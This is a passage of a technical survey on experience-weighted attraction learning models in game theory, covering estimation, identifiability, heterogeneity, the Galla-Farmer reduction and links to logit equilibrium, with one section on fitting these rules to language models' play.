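In a game with a pure equilibrium, W = 1, so δ rises to 1 as the opponent settles down. δ cannot exceed 1/2 in Matching Pennies or 1/3 in rock-paper-scissors, which agrees with the low estimates of δ in games with mixed equilibria. When the opponent's behaviour changes rapidly, δ falls and the player becomes more likely to repeat earlier choices. Camerer and colleagues compare this to freezing in the face of danger.

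For κ they use the Gini coefficient of the player's own choice frequencies, best known as a measure of income inequality. It is near 0 for a player who spreads choices evenly and rises as the player concentrates on a few actions. Once players have begun to specialise, their attractions therefore accumulate payoffs and they lock in to those actions.

Camerer and colleagues compared this version with its rivals on seven games, counting a set of games with mixed equilibria as one. In the continental divide game, seven people each choose a number from 1 to 14 and earn an amount that depends on their own choice and the group's median. Small differences at the start lead groups to different equilibria. The others are a median-action coordination game, a beauty contest, a price-matching game, a patent race, and a "pot game" in which players enter one of two markets of different sizes. Camerer and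 colleagues estimated each model's parameters on 70% of the subjects, then used those parameters to forecast every choice of the other 30%. The table gives the log-likelihood of those forecasts. The belief model is weighted fictitious play, the reinforcement model adjusts for how variable payoffs are, and QRE stands for quantal response equilibrium.

| Game | Choices forecast | Self-tuning EWA | EWA | Belief | Reinforcement | QRE |
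|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continental divide | 315 | −470 | −460 | −565 | −557 | −806 |
| Median action | 160 | −104 | −83 | −95 | −105 | −285 |
| Beauty contest | 580 | −2,119 | −2,042 | −2,051 | −2,504 | −2,497 |
| Price matching | 160 | −445 | −443 | −465 | −561 | −720 |
| Mixed equilibria | 960 | −1,382 | −1,387 | −1,405 | −1,392 | −1,400 |
| Patent race | 1,760 | −1,897 | −1,878 | −2,279 | −1,864 | −2,914 |
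| Pot games | 739 | −436 | −437 | −471 | −429 | −509 |

EWA with parameters estimated separately for each game has the best score in four games, reinforcement in two and self-tuning EWA in one. Summed over the seven games, EWA scores −6,730 and self-tuning EWA −6,853, but EWA has five estimated parameters per game and self-tuning EWA has one. When all the games share one set of parameters except β, which is still estimated for each game, self-tuning EWA scores better than EWA. EWA drops to −7,100, while self-tuning EWA stays at −6,853 because β is its only estimated parameter. Belief learning falls to −7,935, and reinforcement and QRE both fall below −9,000. The shared-parameter comparison is the better argument for using self-tuning EWA in a game with no data of its own, although the model still needs a value for β.

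QRE does badly because it gives the same choice probabilities in round 1 as in round 10. In the beauty contest, subjects started around the middle of the range, but by the fifth round half of them were choosing numbers between 1 and 10, and no fixed distribution can fit that change. In the continental divide game, QRE predicted the right action 5% of the time, compared with 7% for random guessing. These scores cover whole sessions, so they are evidence against QRE as a description of learning, but play may still end up near it.

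In games with mixed equilibria, the models score almost the same, and QRE scores better than belief learning. The best and worst scores differ by 23 over 960 choices, so the best model gave the average observed choice only about 2% more probability than the worst. Any conclusion about δ from such games therefore rests on very small differences.

The designers of a rule can also overfit by trying many formulas on the same games. To check for this, Camerer and colleagues announced at conferences in 2001 that they would analyse all the data people sent them by the end of the year. They received three samples and had analysed one when the chapter was written, another beauty contest with 80 choices to forecast. EWA and belief learning both scored −279, self-tuning EWA −309, reinforcement −344 and QRE −346. Self-tuning EWA's result is respectable, but it comes from one small sample of a game already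 among the seven.

*The Economics of Learning Models*, an earlier paper by Ho, Camerer and Chong, instead evaluates models by how much more subjects would have earned by following their advice, allowing for the effect of that advice on later rounds. Most models would have raised earnings, and self-tuning EWA would have raised them most.

### Whether data can identify the rule

A good fit doesn't prove that the player uses the fitted rule. Salmon (2001) simulated play from known learning rules and tested whether the usual estimation methods could recover the rule that produced the data. The methods can pick the wrong rule because quite different rules can produce similar choices. Fudenberg and Levine raise a similar caution about the power of experimental data. Camerer and colleagues, however, conclude from Salmon and from Cabrales and Garcia-Fontes (2000) that if a simpler reinforcement or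 belief rule had produced the data, EWA estimates would generally reveal it, for many games and reasonable sample sizes.

Both sides can be right, because some parameters are impossible to separate in some games, however long the experiment. For example, in Matching Pennies with payoffs of +1 and −1, if the attractions start out equal, a player with δ = 1 behaves like one with δ = 0 and twice the β, so both settings have the same likelihood. Subtracting the lowest payoff from every payoff makes the two settings distinguishable, but only by assuming that players treat the lowest payoff as zero.

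A second overlap, between κ and β, occurs in every game. Once N has settled at its long-run value, the rule divides every new payoff by the same number, so κ and β affect choices only through the ratio β/N. At α = 0.2, a player with κ = 1 and β = 1 is therefore indistinguishable after the opening rounds from one with κ = 0.5 and β = 1.67 or one with κ = 0 and β = 5. The data can separate κ from β only in early play, while N is still changing and the initial attractions still matter.

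This is less of a problem for predicting long-run play than for psychology, since parameter sets that produce the same choices also produce the same long-run play. But estimates from one study have to be used together, because combining β from one study with κ from another can change a player's sensitivity fivefold in this example.

### Players who differ

Most early fits estimated one set of parameters for a whole group. Wilcox (2006) showed that when players differ, this biases model comparisons towards reinforcement learning. Camerer and colleagues acknowledge a 2003 version of the result, in which differences among players lower the estimate of δ in games with mixed equilibria. This may explain why low values so often fit well in those games.

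A stylised case shows how the bias can arise. Suppose half the players show Heads 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, whatever happens, so nobody learns anything. In the pooled data, a player who has just shown Heads shows it again with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. After three Heads in a row, the probability is 0.79. A reinforcement rule with δ = 0 and positive payoffs reproduces this persistence, because each choice raises the attraction of the action taken. A belief learning rule can't reproduce it, because its attractions depend only on the opponents' moves. Past choices predict the next one here only because they indicate the player's type, but the pooled fit attributes the pattern to learning.

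One way to allow for such differences is to divide players into two segments, each with its own parameters, as Camerer and Ho (1998) did in *Experience weighted attraction learning in coordination games*. They found that players in weak-link and median-action games did differ, and that players adjusted their learning parameters only very slightly over time. Such slight adjustment is hard to reconcile with self-tuning EWA, in which α can jump from 0 to 0.8 in one round.

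Ho, Wang and Camerer (2008) estimated the parameters separately for each player. The players fell into two clusters, neither of which matched the traditional reinforcement or belief learner. Estimating each player separately removes the pooling bias but makes the estimates noisier, since each set of parameters is based on one person's choices.

Self-tuning EWA also lets α, δ and κ vary from player to player, which its designers count as an advantage. But this variation comes entirely from the players' histories, so two people who have seen and done the same things must have the same parameters. The rule therefore cannot represent the players in the stylised case above, whose habits differ from the start.

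### Fits to language models

Researchers have begun to fit the same rules to AI systems. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 184 people and several hundred instances of two 2025 language models, DeepSeek and OpenAI's GPT-5, play rock-paper-scissors against programs that reasoned zero, one or two steps ahead. Each game was against one program and lasted 40 rounds. Sohail and colleagues fitted six models, including full EWA and self-tuning EWA, to each participant by maximum likelihood, and used a Bayesian method to estimate which model was most common in each group.

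Neither version of EWA fitted best in any group. The best-fitting model for both the people and DeepSeek under an ordinary prompt was one in which players keep revising their estimate of how many steps ahead the opponent thinks. When DeepSeek was prompted to predict the opponent's move before choosing, fictitious play fitted best. GPT-5 was closest to a different model of recursive reasoning.

This experiment was a hard test for EWA. Winning depended on guessing the opponent's depth of reasoning, but an EWA player reacts to past payoffs and forms no view of how the opponent thinks. The language models also received only the last ten rounds of history, which limits what a fit can show about their memory. The result is evidence against using EWA to model players who face a strategic opponent they can out-think, but it is much weaker evidence about two learners adapting to each other.

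In a second experiment, an inspection game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. EWA was not tested, but the results bear on any learning rule fitted one step ahead. For DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 under ordinary prompts, a simple reinforcement rule of the Q-learning type had the best predictive score. Sohail and colleagues then used the fitted rules alone to simulate play. The simulated DeepSeek players worked in 66% of rounds, whereas the real ones had worked in 1.4%. For GPT-4.1 the figures were 59% and 4.8%. The best model for the human players, a kind of belief learning that also accounts for how the opponent will react, produced a work rate of 35%, against an actual 34%.

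Camerer and colleagues say that, with human data, simulating whole paths has led them to the same conclusions as comparing likelihoods. The inspection game is still a reason to simulate whole paths before using any fitted rule to predict where play ends up.

Copies of one language model under one prompt barely differed from one another in the inspection game, so pooling them under a common set of parameters does little harm. For the same reason, a hundred copies provide less information than a hundred people, and the first attempt to estimate group averages for the language models gave unstable results under the loose assumptions that had worked for the humans.

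### Which sensitivities evolve

It remains unclear how much an estimate of β might change if players gained experience or faced competition. Selection need not increase β without limit, and *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, by Couto, Santos and Hilbe, shows why by letting payoff sensitivity evolve.

Their main model uses a simpler rule than EWA. In each step, one of two players compares the current payoff π with the payoff π′ that the other action would earn against the same opponent, and switches with probability 1/[1 + exp(−β(π′ − π))], where β is the player's sensitivity to the payoff difference. Over many steps, each player earns an average payoff that depends on both players' β. In the long run, players with higher average payoffs have more offspring, who inherit their β with occasional small mutations.

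In the Prisoner's Dilemma, β kept rising, because the more sensitive player defects more often and earns more. In many snowdrift games, where each player wants to defect if the other cooperates and to cooperate if the other defects, β stopped at a finite value. These games have two pure equilibria, and each player prefers the one in which the other cooperates.

One of their examples shows how noise can help a player. If one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector earns 1.5 and the cooperator 0.1. If both cooperate, each earns 1, and if both defect, each earns 0. Suppose the noisy player has β = 2 and the sensitive player has β = 16. When the noisy player is earning 0.1, he or she switches to defection with probability 0.45 at each opportunity. Both then earn 0, and the sensitive player cooperates with probability 0.83 when given the chance to move. The noisy player now earns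 1.5 and leaves that position with probability 0.27 per opportunity. When the sensitive player is earning 0.1, he or she switches with probability only 0.17. The noisy player therefore spends more time in the equilibrium he or she prefers, and earns more overall.

Two players with β = 16 would still reach an equilibrium more often than two with β = 2, 91% of the time against 63%. Selection first raises β from zero but, in this example, stops raising it well below 6. The model doesn't penalize players for thinking harder, so the limit comes entirely from strategic advantage.

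In some stag-hunt games, where both players do best by cooperating but defecting is safer, the population split into groups with different sensitivities. If human sensitivities evolved in a similar way, using a single β for a whole population would be wrong even in principle, and a modeller would need to know the mix of types as well as the average sensitivity.

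## Reducing the rule to two parameters

Full EWA is hard to analyse, partly because each player reacts to moves that the opponent draws at random. Galla and Farmer made four assumptions that reduce it to a rule with only two parameters, α and β. Much of what is known about the long-run behaviour of EWA concerns this reduced rule, so what the assumptions leave out matters to anyone who uses those results.

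### From the full rule to the map

Start with the experience weight. If N has stopped changing, then N(t) and N(t − 1) share a value N*, and the update for N gives

N* = (1 − α)(1 − κ)N* + 1, so N* = 1/[1 − (1 − α)(1 − κ)].

In the attraction formula, N* cancels from the first term and only divides the new payoff:

Q_i(t) = (1 − α) Q_i(t − 1) + [1 − (1 − α)(1 − κ)] w_i(t) π_i(t).

Now set δ = 1, so that w_i(t) = 1 for every action, taken or not. Then set κ = 1, which turns the square bracket into 1:

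Q_i(t) = (1 − α) Q_i(t − 1) + π_i(t).

Chance still enters through π_i(t), which depends on the move the opponent happened to make. To remove it, suppose that the players meet a very large number of times between updates, hold their strategies fixed in the meantime, and then update on the average payoffs. In the limit of infinitely many meetings, the average payoff of action i equals its expected payoff against the opponent's mixed strategy,

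π̄_i(t) = Σ_j π(i, j) y_j(t),

where y_j(t) is the probability that the opponent plays move j. With several opponents, j stands for a combination of moves, whose probability is the product of the individual ones. Each "round" t is now a whole batch of meetings.

The attractions can now be eliminated. By the logit formula, exp(βQ_i(t − 1)) equals P_i(t) times a sum that is the same for every action. Substituting this into the logit formula for the next round, the common sum cancels and leaves

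P_i(t + 1) = P_i(t)^(1−α) exp(βπ̄_i(t)) / Σ_k P_k(t)^(1−α) exp(βπ̄_k(t)).

In the Galla-Farmer rule, the new probability of an action is proportional to its old probability raised to the power 1 − α, multiplied by the exponential of β times its expected payoff. All players update at once, each using their own payoffs. Their current strategies determine all later ones, so 98 numbers describe the state of a game between two players with 50 actions each. There are 49 for each player because the probabilities sum to 1, which fixes the last one.

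The rule is easier to read as a statement about the odds between two actions i and k:

ln[P_i(t + 1)/P_k(t + 1)] = (1 − α) ln[P_i(t)/P_k(t)] + β[π̄_i(t) − π̄_k(t)].

Each round shrinks the old log-odds by the fraction α and adds β times the payoff difference. For example, suppose two players play Matching Pennies with payoffs of +1 and −1, α = 0.2 and β = 1, and Row starts at 50% Heads and Column at 60%. Row, who wants to match, expects +0.2 from Heads and −0.2 from Tails, so Row's log-odds rise from 0 to 0.4 and the probability of Heads rises to 59.9%. Column expects 0 from both sides, so only forgetting changes Column's log-odds, and the probability of Heads falls to 58.0%. After another round, Row's probability of Heads is 65.5%, while Column's has fallen to 46.6% because Column wants to mismatch.

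### Full forgetting and perfect memory

At α = 1 the old probabilities drop out and the map becomes

P_i(t + 1) = exp(βπ̄_i(t)) / Σ_k exp(βπ̄_k(t)),

a logit response to the strategy the opponent used in the last round. The player's own past has no influence. If Column shows Heads 60% of the time and β = 1, Row moves to 0.599 whether Row had been at 0.01 or 0.99. As β grows without limit, this becomes the best response to the opponent's last strategy. Pangallo and colleagues describe the α = 1 end as a discrete-time version of the logit dynamics, equations in which strategies move at a steady rate towards the current logit response. The map jumps all the way there in one step.

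At α = 0 nothing fades:

P_i(t + 1) = P_i(t) exp(βπ̄_i(t)) / Σ_k P_k(t) exp(βπ̄_k(t)).

This is multiplicative weights, the same procedure as the exponential weights that Falniowski and Mertikopoulos studied. Each action's probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with its payoff, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. For small β, exp(βπ̄_i) is close to 1 + βπ̄_i, and the map is approximately

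P_i(t + 1) ≈ P_i(t)[1 + β(π̄_i(t) − average payoff)],

which is a stepwise form of the replicator dynamics. The approximation gets worse as β rises. If Row is at 50% Heads and Column at 60%, then at β = 0.1 both formulas move Row to 0.51. At β = 5 the exact map moves Row to 0.88, while the approximation has Row showing Heads with certainty.

For any α above 0, forgetting limits how strongly a strategy can favor one action over another. If action i never earns more than Δ above action k, the log-odds of i against k cannot stay above βΔ/α. This limit can be very large when memory is long. In one of Galla and Farmer's simulations, with β = 0.01, an action's probability fell as low as 10⁻⁷². At α = 0 there is no limit, and an action with a bad enough record may take a very long time to regain probability even after it becomes the best choice.

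### Other values of kappa

Setting κ = 1 costs nothing once N has settled, because κ then affects choices only through the ratio β/N. For any other κ the map keeps its form, with β replaced by

β̃ = β[1 − (1 − α)(1 − κ)],

which is β/N*. The table gives β̃ as a multiple of β.

| κ | α = 0.02 | α = 0.2 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.265 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.6 | 1 |
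| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Any result for κ = 1 therefore carries over to another κ if we replace β with β̃. Suppose a fit gives α = 0.1, β = 3.3 and κ = 0.15. Then α/β is 0.03, the figure that Galla and Farmer take from pooled data, but β̃ is only 0.78, so the ratio to use in the reduced rule, α/β̃, is about 0.13.

The table also shows that "longer memory" can mean two different things. When κ = 1, lowering α makes old payoffs last longer without changing the weight of a new payoff. When κ = 0, β̃ = αβ, so lowering α also makes each new payoff count for less. According to Pangallo and colleagues, this difference explains why longer memory stabilizes play under some learning rules and destabilizes it under others.

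### The opening rounds

Assuming that N has settled ignores early learning. The gap between N and N* shrinks by the factor (1 − α)(1 − κ) each round. N usually settles within a few rounds, but with α = 0.02 and κ = 0 the factor is 0.98, and half the gap is left after 34 rounds. A player who began with N(0) = 1 would then have an N of about 25 instead of 50, and would give new payoffs twice the weight that the reduced rule does. The reduced rule would still describe such a player poorly at the end of a 40-round experiment.

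In fictitious play (α = κ = 0), N never reaches a fixed value and β̃ is zero, so the map wrongly implies that the players' strategies never change. Pangallo and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping α above 0 and taking the limit α → 0 only at the end of the analysis, which recovers the known convergence results for fictitious play in two-action games.

The opening rounds matter most in games with several stable rest points. Camerer and colleagues report that in the continental divide game, the five groups whose first median choice was below 7 all ended at the low equilibrium, and the five that started above 7 all ended at the high one, which pays about twice as much. In such games, it is safer to start the reduced rule from the strategies players use once N has nearly settled than from their first-round choices.

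### Counting forgone payoffs in full

Of the four assumptions, δ = 1 is the hardest to reconcile with data on people, since Camerer and Ho estimated δ at around 0.5. But it makes the theory much simpler, because only the differences between a player's payoffs against the same opposing move then affect the map. In a two-action game, the eight payoffs reduce to four such differences, and adding a constant to every payoff does not change the map.

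If δ is below 1, the exponent for action i in the deterministic map becomes β̃[δ + (1 − δ)P_i(t)]π̄_i(t). Adding a constant c to all payoffs now adds β̃δc, which is the same for every action and cancels, and β̃(1 − δ)cP_i(t), which is largest in magnitude for the action the player takes most often. A positive constant therefore strengthens the player's habits, and a negative one weakens them.

Adding a constant to every payoff can change where play ends up. Suppose that mutual cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma earns each player 2, that defecting against a cooperator earns 3, and that both players forget nothing and have so far cooperated. Each round adds 2 to the score for cooperating and 3δ to the score for defecting (both multiplied by the same factor if κ is below 1). Cooperation's lead grows as long as δ is below 2/3, the same threshold that Pangallo and colleagues find in their example.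 Adding 7 to every payoff makes the comparison 9 against 10δ, so cooperation lasts for any δ below 0.9. Subtracting 2 from the original payoffs makes it 0 against δ, so cooperation breaks down for every δ above 0. With δ = 0.5, cooperation therefore survives on the first two scales but not the third, and with δ = 1 it breaks down on all three.

*Monetary Payoff and Utility Function in Adaptive Learning Models* (Xie, 2019) proves that adding a constant to all payoffs changes the learning path for a wide range of rules that discount forgone payoffs. Xie likens this to the sunk-cost fallacy, because players let what they have already received influence a choice that it should not affect. The constant can be read as a measure of how successful a player considers an outcome that pays zero dollars. Data from two earlier sets of experiments lead Xie to reject the usual assumption that players treat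 the money amounts as their utilities. The subjects were risk averse and counted a payoff of zero as a failure. Imposing the usual assumption biased the estimates of the learning parameters, δ most of all, which casts some doubt on published estimates of δ.

The remedy is to estimate the constant along with the other parameters. Xie (2021), in *Empirical properties and identification of adaptive learning models in behavioral game theory*, shows that this is possible under weak conditions, but it takes a lot of data. The simulations in the 2019 paper recover the parameters reliably with around 1,000 subjects, far more than the 40 or so that used to be common.

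Erev, Bereby-Meyer and Roth (1999), in *The effect of adding a constant to all payoffs*, ran experiments on simple decision tasks and found that the constant affected learning, and not only for individuals deciding under uncertainty. The effect was not linear, and they could not explain this by whether the range of payoffs included zero. The Galla-Farmer rule, applied to the money amounts, predicts no effect. However, if people value an extra dollar less when they are already earning more, adding a positive constant shrinks the differences in utility between actions, which would affect even a player with δ = 1. The experiments therefore don't quite prove that δ is below 1.

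The assumption is much safer for learners designed to calculate the payoff of every action, as many algorithms are. For people, a prediction from the Galla-Farmer rule is best treated as provisional if a lower δ would change it. The choice of rule can matter even among special cases of EWA, since the four that *Evolution of noisy learning in games* examined sometimes gave rather different results for the same game.

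### Expected payoffs in place of actual ones

Real players rarely meet many times between updates, but experimenters can approximate this. Pangallo and colleagues cite Conlisk's idea of putting the players in separate rooms, where each enters several moves at a computer before learning what the other did. They also cite an experiment by Bloomfield that carried out this idea. Cheung and Friedman matched every player with everyone in an opposing group, which has a similar effect.

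If players update after every round instead, the deterministic limit can hide a lot of movement. Suppose Column tosses a fair coin every round, and Row has α = 0.2, β = 1, δ = 1 and κ = 1. In the deterministic map, Row settles at 50% Heads. If Row updates after every toss, the log-odds have a standard deviation of 3.3, so the probability of Heads typically ranges from about 0.03 to 0.97. If Row updates on the average of 100 tosses, the standard deviation falls to 0.33 and the typical range narrows to 0.42 to 0.58. Cutting β to 0.1 while still updating after every toss gives the same range, because a player with low sensitivity does much of the averaging through memory. The deterministic map is therefore a better guide to individual play when β is small, although simulations by Pangallo and colleagues suggest that noise usually blurs the deterministic pattern without replacing it.

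In the deterministic limit, players in coordination games with large β and small α can sometimes alternate forever between the two mismatched pairs of actions, because each switches to the action the other has just abandoned. A single mistake by either player would end the cycle and lead them to an equilibrium, so Pangallo and colleagues disregard these cycles as an artefact of the approximation.

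## Finding the rest points and their link to logit equilibrium

A modeller can find the rest points of the Galla-Farmer rule without simulating play, because they are logit equilibria, a concept economists had already defined for other reasons.

### Quantal response equilibrium

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, asked what equilibrium looks like among players who make mistakes. Their players favour actions with higher expected payoffs without always choosing the best one, and they expect the same of everyone else. A quantal response equilibrium is a state that is consistent with this behaviour for all players at once. With logit choice and sensitivity s, every action i of every player satisfies

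P_i = exp(sπ̄_i) / Σ_k exp(sπ̄_k),

where π̄_i is the expected payoff of action i against the probabilities that the other players actually use. The definition is circular, since each player's probabilities depend on everyone else's, but McKelvey and Palfrey proved that a solution always exists.

A Prisoner's Dilemma shows how the solution changes with s. Two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn 2 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 4 while the cooperator earns 0. Defecting therefore earns 1 more than cooperating against a cooperator and 2 more against a defector. If each player defects with probability p, the expected advantage of defecting is 1 + p, so the equilibrium solves ln[p/(1 − p)] = s(1 + p).

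| Sensitivity s | Probability of defecting |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 0.538 |
| 1 | 0.866 |
| 3 | 0.998 |

Nash equilibrium predicts that players always defect. In the logit equilibrium, they almost always defect at s = 3 and defect about half the time at s = 0.1.

Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) showed in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that, without further assumptions about the players' errors, quantal response equilibrium can fit any behaviour in any normal-form game. The logit formula restricts the errors, so it cannot fit all behaviour. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, for example, no value of s gives a cooperation rate above one half.

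### From the map to the equilibrium

At a rest point, P_i(t + 1) and P_i(t) are the same number, P_i. The map then becomes

P_i = P_i^(1−α) exp(βπ̄_i) / Z,

where Z is the sum in the denominator, the same for all of a player's actions. If α and every P_i are above 0, dividing both sides by P_i^(1−α) gives P_i^α = exp(βπ̄_i)/Z. Raising both sides to the power 1/α gives

P_i = exp[(β/α)π̄_i] / Z^(1/α).

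Since the probabilities add up to 1, the denominator must equal the sum of the exponentials. The result is the logit equilibrium with s = β/α. The steps also work in reverse, so every logit equilibrium at that sensitivity is a rest point.

The argument is more intuitive in terms of attractions. If an action keeps earning π̄_i and payoffs accumulate, its attraction levels off at π̄_i/α, where forgetting cancels each new payoff. The logit formula multiplies this by β, so s = β/α. If payoffs are averaged, the attraction levels off at π̄_i, so memory loss drops out and s = β.

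For values of κ in between, we can replace β by the β̃ of the previous section and divide by α. The effective sensitivity is then

s = β(1 − κ + κ/α).

| Memory loss α | s at κ = 0 | s at κ = 0.5 | s at κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | β | β | β |
| 0.5 | β | 1.5β | 2β |
| 0.1 | β | 5.5β | 10β |
| 0.01 | β | 50.5β | 100β |

At κ = 1, players who forget less settle nearer to Nash equilibrium, if they settle at all. At κ = 0, how much players forget doesn't affect where the rest points are.

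Quantal response equilibrium originally described players who understand that others make mistakes. If EWA learners reach the same state, they do so by reacting to payoffs. Galla and Farmer also show that the rest points are the same in discrete and continuous time, so the size of the learning step affects only whether play reaches them.

Because a logit equilibrium always exists, the map has at least one rest point in every finite game when α is above 0, but play does not always converge to one. In Matching Pennies, x = y = 1/2 is a rest point at every sensitivity, yet play moves away from it for some values of α and β.

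### Strategies that leave out an action

The derivation assumed that every action has a positive probability. Pure strategies are also rest points when α is below 1, because the map multiplies an action's old probability, raised to the power 1 − α, by a finite number, so a probability of zero stays zero.

These rest points are unstable whenever α is above 0, as Pangallo and colleagues prove for two-action games. Forgetting limits the log-odds between two actions, so when a player is almost certain to choose one action, the log-odds fall back below that limit and the neglected action regains probability. The same reasoning applies in larger games to any mixed strategy that leaves out an action.

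When α = 0, no term pulls the log-odds back toward zero. Pangallo and colleagues show that the pure Nash equilibria are then stable, while the other pure outcomes remain unstable.

### Rest points far from Nash equilibrium

As s grows, the logit equilibria approach Nash equilibria. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that some Nash equilibria are never approached this way, and that in almost all games, starting from uniform play at s = 0 and following the logit equilibrium continuously as s rises leads to exactly one Nash equilibrium.

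At moderate s, rest points may not resemble any Nash equilibrium. Kianercy and Galstyan (2011), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, found games with one Nash equilibrium and three rest points. They modeled Q-learning with logit choice, whose rest points are also logit equilibria, and let the two players have different sensitivities.

In one game of this kind, Row chooses Up or Down, and Column chooses Left or Right. Up gives Row a payoff 1.1 higher than Down against Left and 0.1 higher against Right. Column does better with Left only if Row plays Up more than 80% of the time. The only Nash equilibrium is Up and Left.

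Suppose Column's sensitivity is so high that Column practically always chooses the better action, while Row has s = 5. If Column plays Left, Row plays Up 99.6% of the time and Column has no reason to change, so this is a rest point. If Column plays Right, Row's advantage from Up is small and Row plays it only 62% of the time. Column does better with Right whenever Row plays Up less than 80% of the time, so this is also a rest point. It exists as long as Row's sensitivity is below about 13.9. Below about 1.3 it is the only rest point, because Row then plays Up less than 80% of the time even against Left.

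A very sensitive Column thus reacts sharply to Row's imprecision, which makes the Nash prediction worse here. Kianercy and Galstyan show that a two-action game with a single Nash equilibrium cannot have such extra rest points if both players have the same sensitivity. A modeller who fits one β to a whole group will therefore never find them in such a game.

### How the worse equilibrium disappears

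When sensitivity is finite, a Nash equilibrium of a coordination game may no longer be a possible outcome. Suppose two players each choose A or B. They earn 6 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. Both (A, A) and (B, B) are Nash equilibria, and in a third equilibrium each player chooses A with probability 1/7.

Take κ = 1 and α = β, so that s = 1. If the other player chooses A with probability x, then A earns 6x and B earns 1 − x. At a rest point where both players use the same x, the log-odds of A must equal 7x − 1. Let u be half of these log-odds. Then x = (1 + tanh u)/2, where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1, and the condition becomes

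u = 1.75 tanh(u) + 1.25.

Repeated substitution solves the equation quickly. Starting from u = 3, the right-hand side gives 2.9913 and then 2.9912, where it stays. This corresponds to x = 0.9975, so both players choose A almost all the time.

A rest point near (B, B) would need a negative u. No such rest point exists, because for negative u the right-hand side exceeds the left by at least 0.89, with the smallest gap at about u = −0.78. The players can't rest at different strategies either. If one player chose A more often than the other, the other would respond by choosing A more often still, which is a contradiction.

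This happens because B's advantage over A is only 1 even if everyone chooses B. At s = 1, that gives log-odds of 1 for B, so players choose it 73% of the time. But against an opponent who chooses A 27% of the time, A earns 1.61 on average and B earns 0.73, so both players move towards A.

The pair (B, B) is still a rest point, but it is unstable. Suppose α = β = 0.2 and each player starts with a one-in-a-million chance of choosing A. Forgetting causes nearly all of the increase in this chance over the first few rounds, and after 10 rounds the chance is 10%. It passes one half in round 16 and reaches 92% in round 20.

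The worse equilibrium reappears when the sensitivity is high enough. Kianercy and Galstyan derived the exact boundary for games with symmetric payoffs, and in this game it is s ≈ 4.39. The table gives the probability of A at each rest point where that probability is the same for all players.

| Sensitivity s | Near (B, B) | In between | Near (A, A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | 0.9975 |
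| 4 | none | none | above 0.9999 |
| 5 | 0.009 | 0.068 | above 0.9999 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.113 | above 0.9999 |
| Nash equilibria | 0 | 0.143 | 1 |

The rest point in between is unstable. For players who begin alike, it separates the starting points that lead to one outer rest point from those that lead to the other. At s = 5, players who start by choosing A more than 6.8% of the time end near (A, A), while players who always best-respond would need to start above 14.3%.

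As s falls, the two rest points on the left move together until they meet at a probability of 0.034 and vanish. Players who had settled near (B, B) then move to (A, A), the better equilibrium, even though the game has not changed. They stay there if their sensitivity later recovers, because that rest point exists at every s above a moderate level.

Parameter estimates have to be quite good to show which side of the boundary a group is on. With α = 0.1 and β = 3.3, the values used in the section on estimation, s is 33 if payoffs accumulate, and players can get stuck at (B, B). If payoffs are averaged, s is 3.3 and they can't. The modeller doesn't need to know κ and β separately, because choices made after the opening rounds identify β/N, and dividing that ratio by α gives the effective sensitivity s.

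Multiplying every payoff by a constant has the same effect on the rest points as multiplying s by that constant. With payoffs of 30 and 5 instead of 6 and 1, players with s = 1 can get stuck at the worse equilibrium. If people's β doesn't adjust to the size of the stakes, higher stakes make bad conventions more durable. Kianercy and Galstyan suggest using this kind of dependence to test learning models, since many experiments have used games such as Matching Pennies, whose rest point hardly changes with sensitivity.

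### Which equilibrium survives

At low sensitivity, the equilibrium that remains is the one whose action has the higher expected payoff against an opponent who chooses at random. Kianercy and Galstyan identify this as the risk-dominant equilibrium in a symmetric game. Pangallo and colleagues describe the effect as helping players reach the efficient equilibrium, the one that is better for both, which is true of the game above but not of all coordination games.

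Suppose A still pays 6 if both choose it and 0 otherwise, but B now pays 5 whatever the other player does. Both choosing A is still the best outcome. Against an opponent who chooses at random, though, A earns 3 on average and B earns 5. At s = 1 the rest-point condition is u = 1.5 tanh(u) − 1, whose only solution has both players choosing B 99.3% of the time. The equilibrium in which both players mostly choose A has disappeared, and it returns only above s ≈ 4.2.

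When neither equilibrium is risk-dominant, the rest points near the two equilibria disappear at the same value of s. If both players earn 1 for matching on either action and 0 otherwise, there are three rest points when s is above 2. As s falls towards 2, the outer two move gradually into the middle one, without the sudden jump seen in the lopsided games. Below 2, only even mixing is left.

### Where the logit link breaks

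All of this assumed δ = 1. If players discount forgone payoffs, the same algebra gives a different rest-point condition:

P_i = exp(s[δ + (1 − δ)P_i]π̄_i) / Σ_k exp(s[δ + (1 − δ)P_k]π̄_k).

Each action's payoff now carries a weight that depends on how often the player chooses that action. A frequent action gets almost full credit for its payoff, while a rare one gets a fraction only slightly above δ, so playing an action often can reinforce its use. The rest points are generally not logit equilibria.

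The difference can be large. In the Prisoner's Dilemma of the previous section, two cooperators earn 2 each and a lone defector earns 3. Let two defectors earn 1 each and a lone cooperator 0, so defecting always earns 1 more. At s = 10, each player cooperates about once in 22,000 rounds in the logit equilibrium. With δ = 0.5, there is also a stable rest point at which each player cooperates 99.1% of the time. Such a rest point exists for any s above about 8.7.

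Rest points can still be logit equilibria when the learner ignores forgone payoffs. A stateless Q-learner also learns only from the action it takes, but it leaves the values of the other actions unchanged. The expected change in a value is zero only when the value equals the action's expected payoff, so every rest point with positive probabilities is still a logit equilibrium. Kianercy and Galstyan mention the practical difficulty that rarely chosen actions are rarely updated, and the remedy of scaling up each update by the rarity of the action.

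### Cooperation when players underweight forgone payoffs

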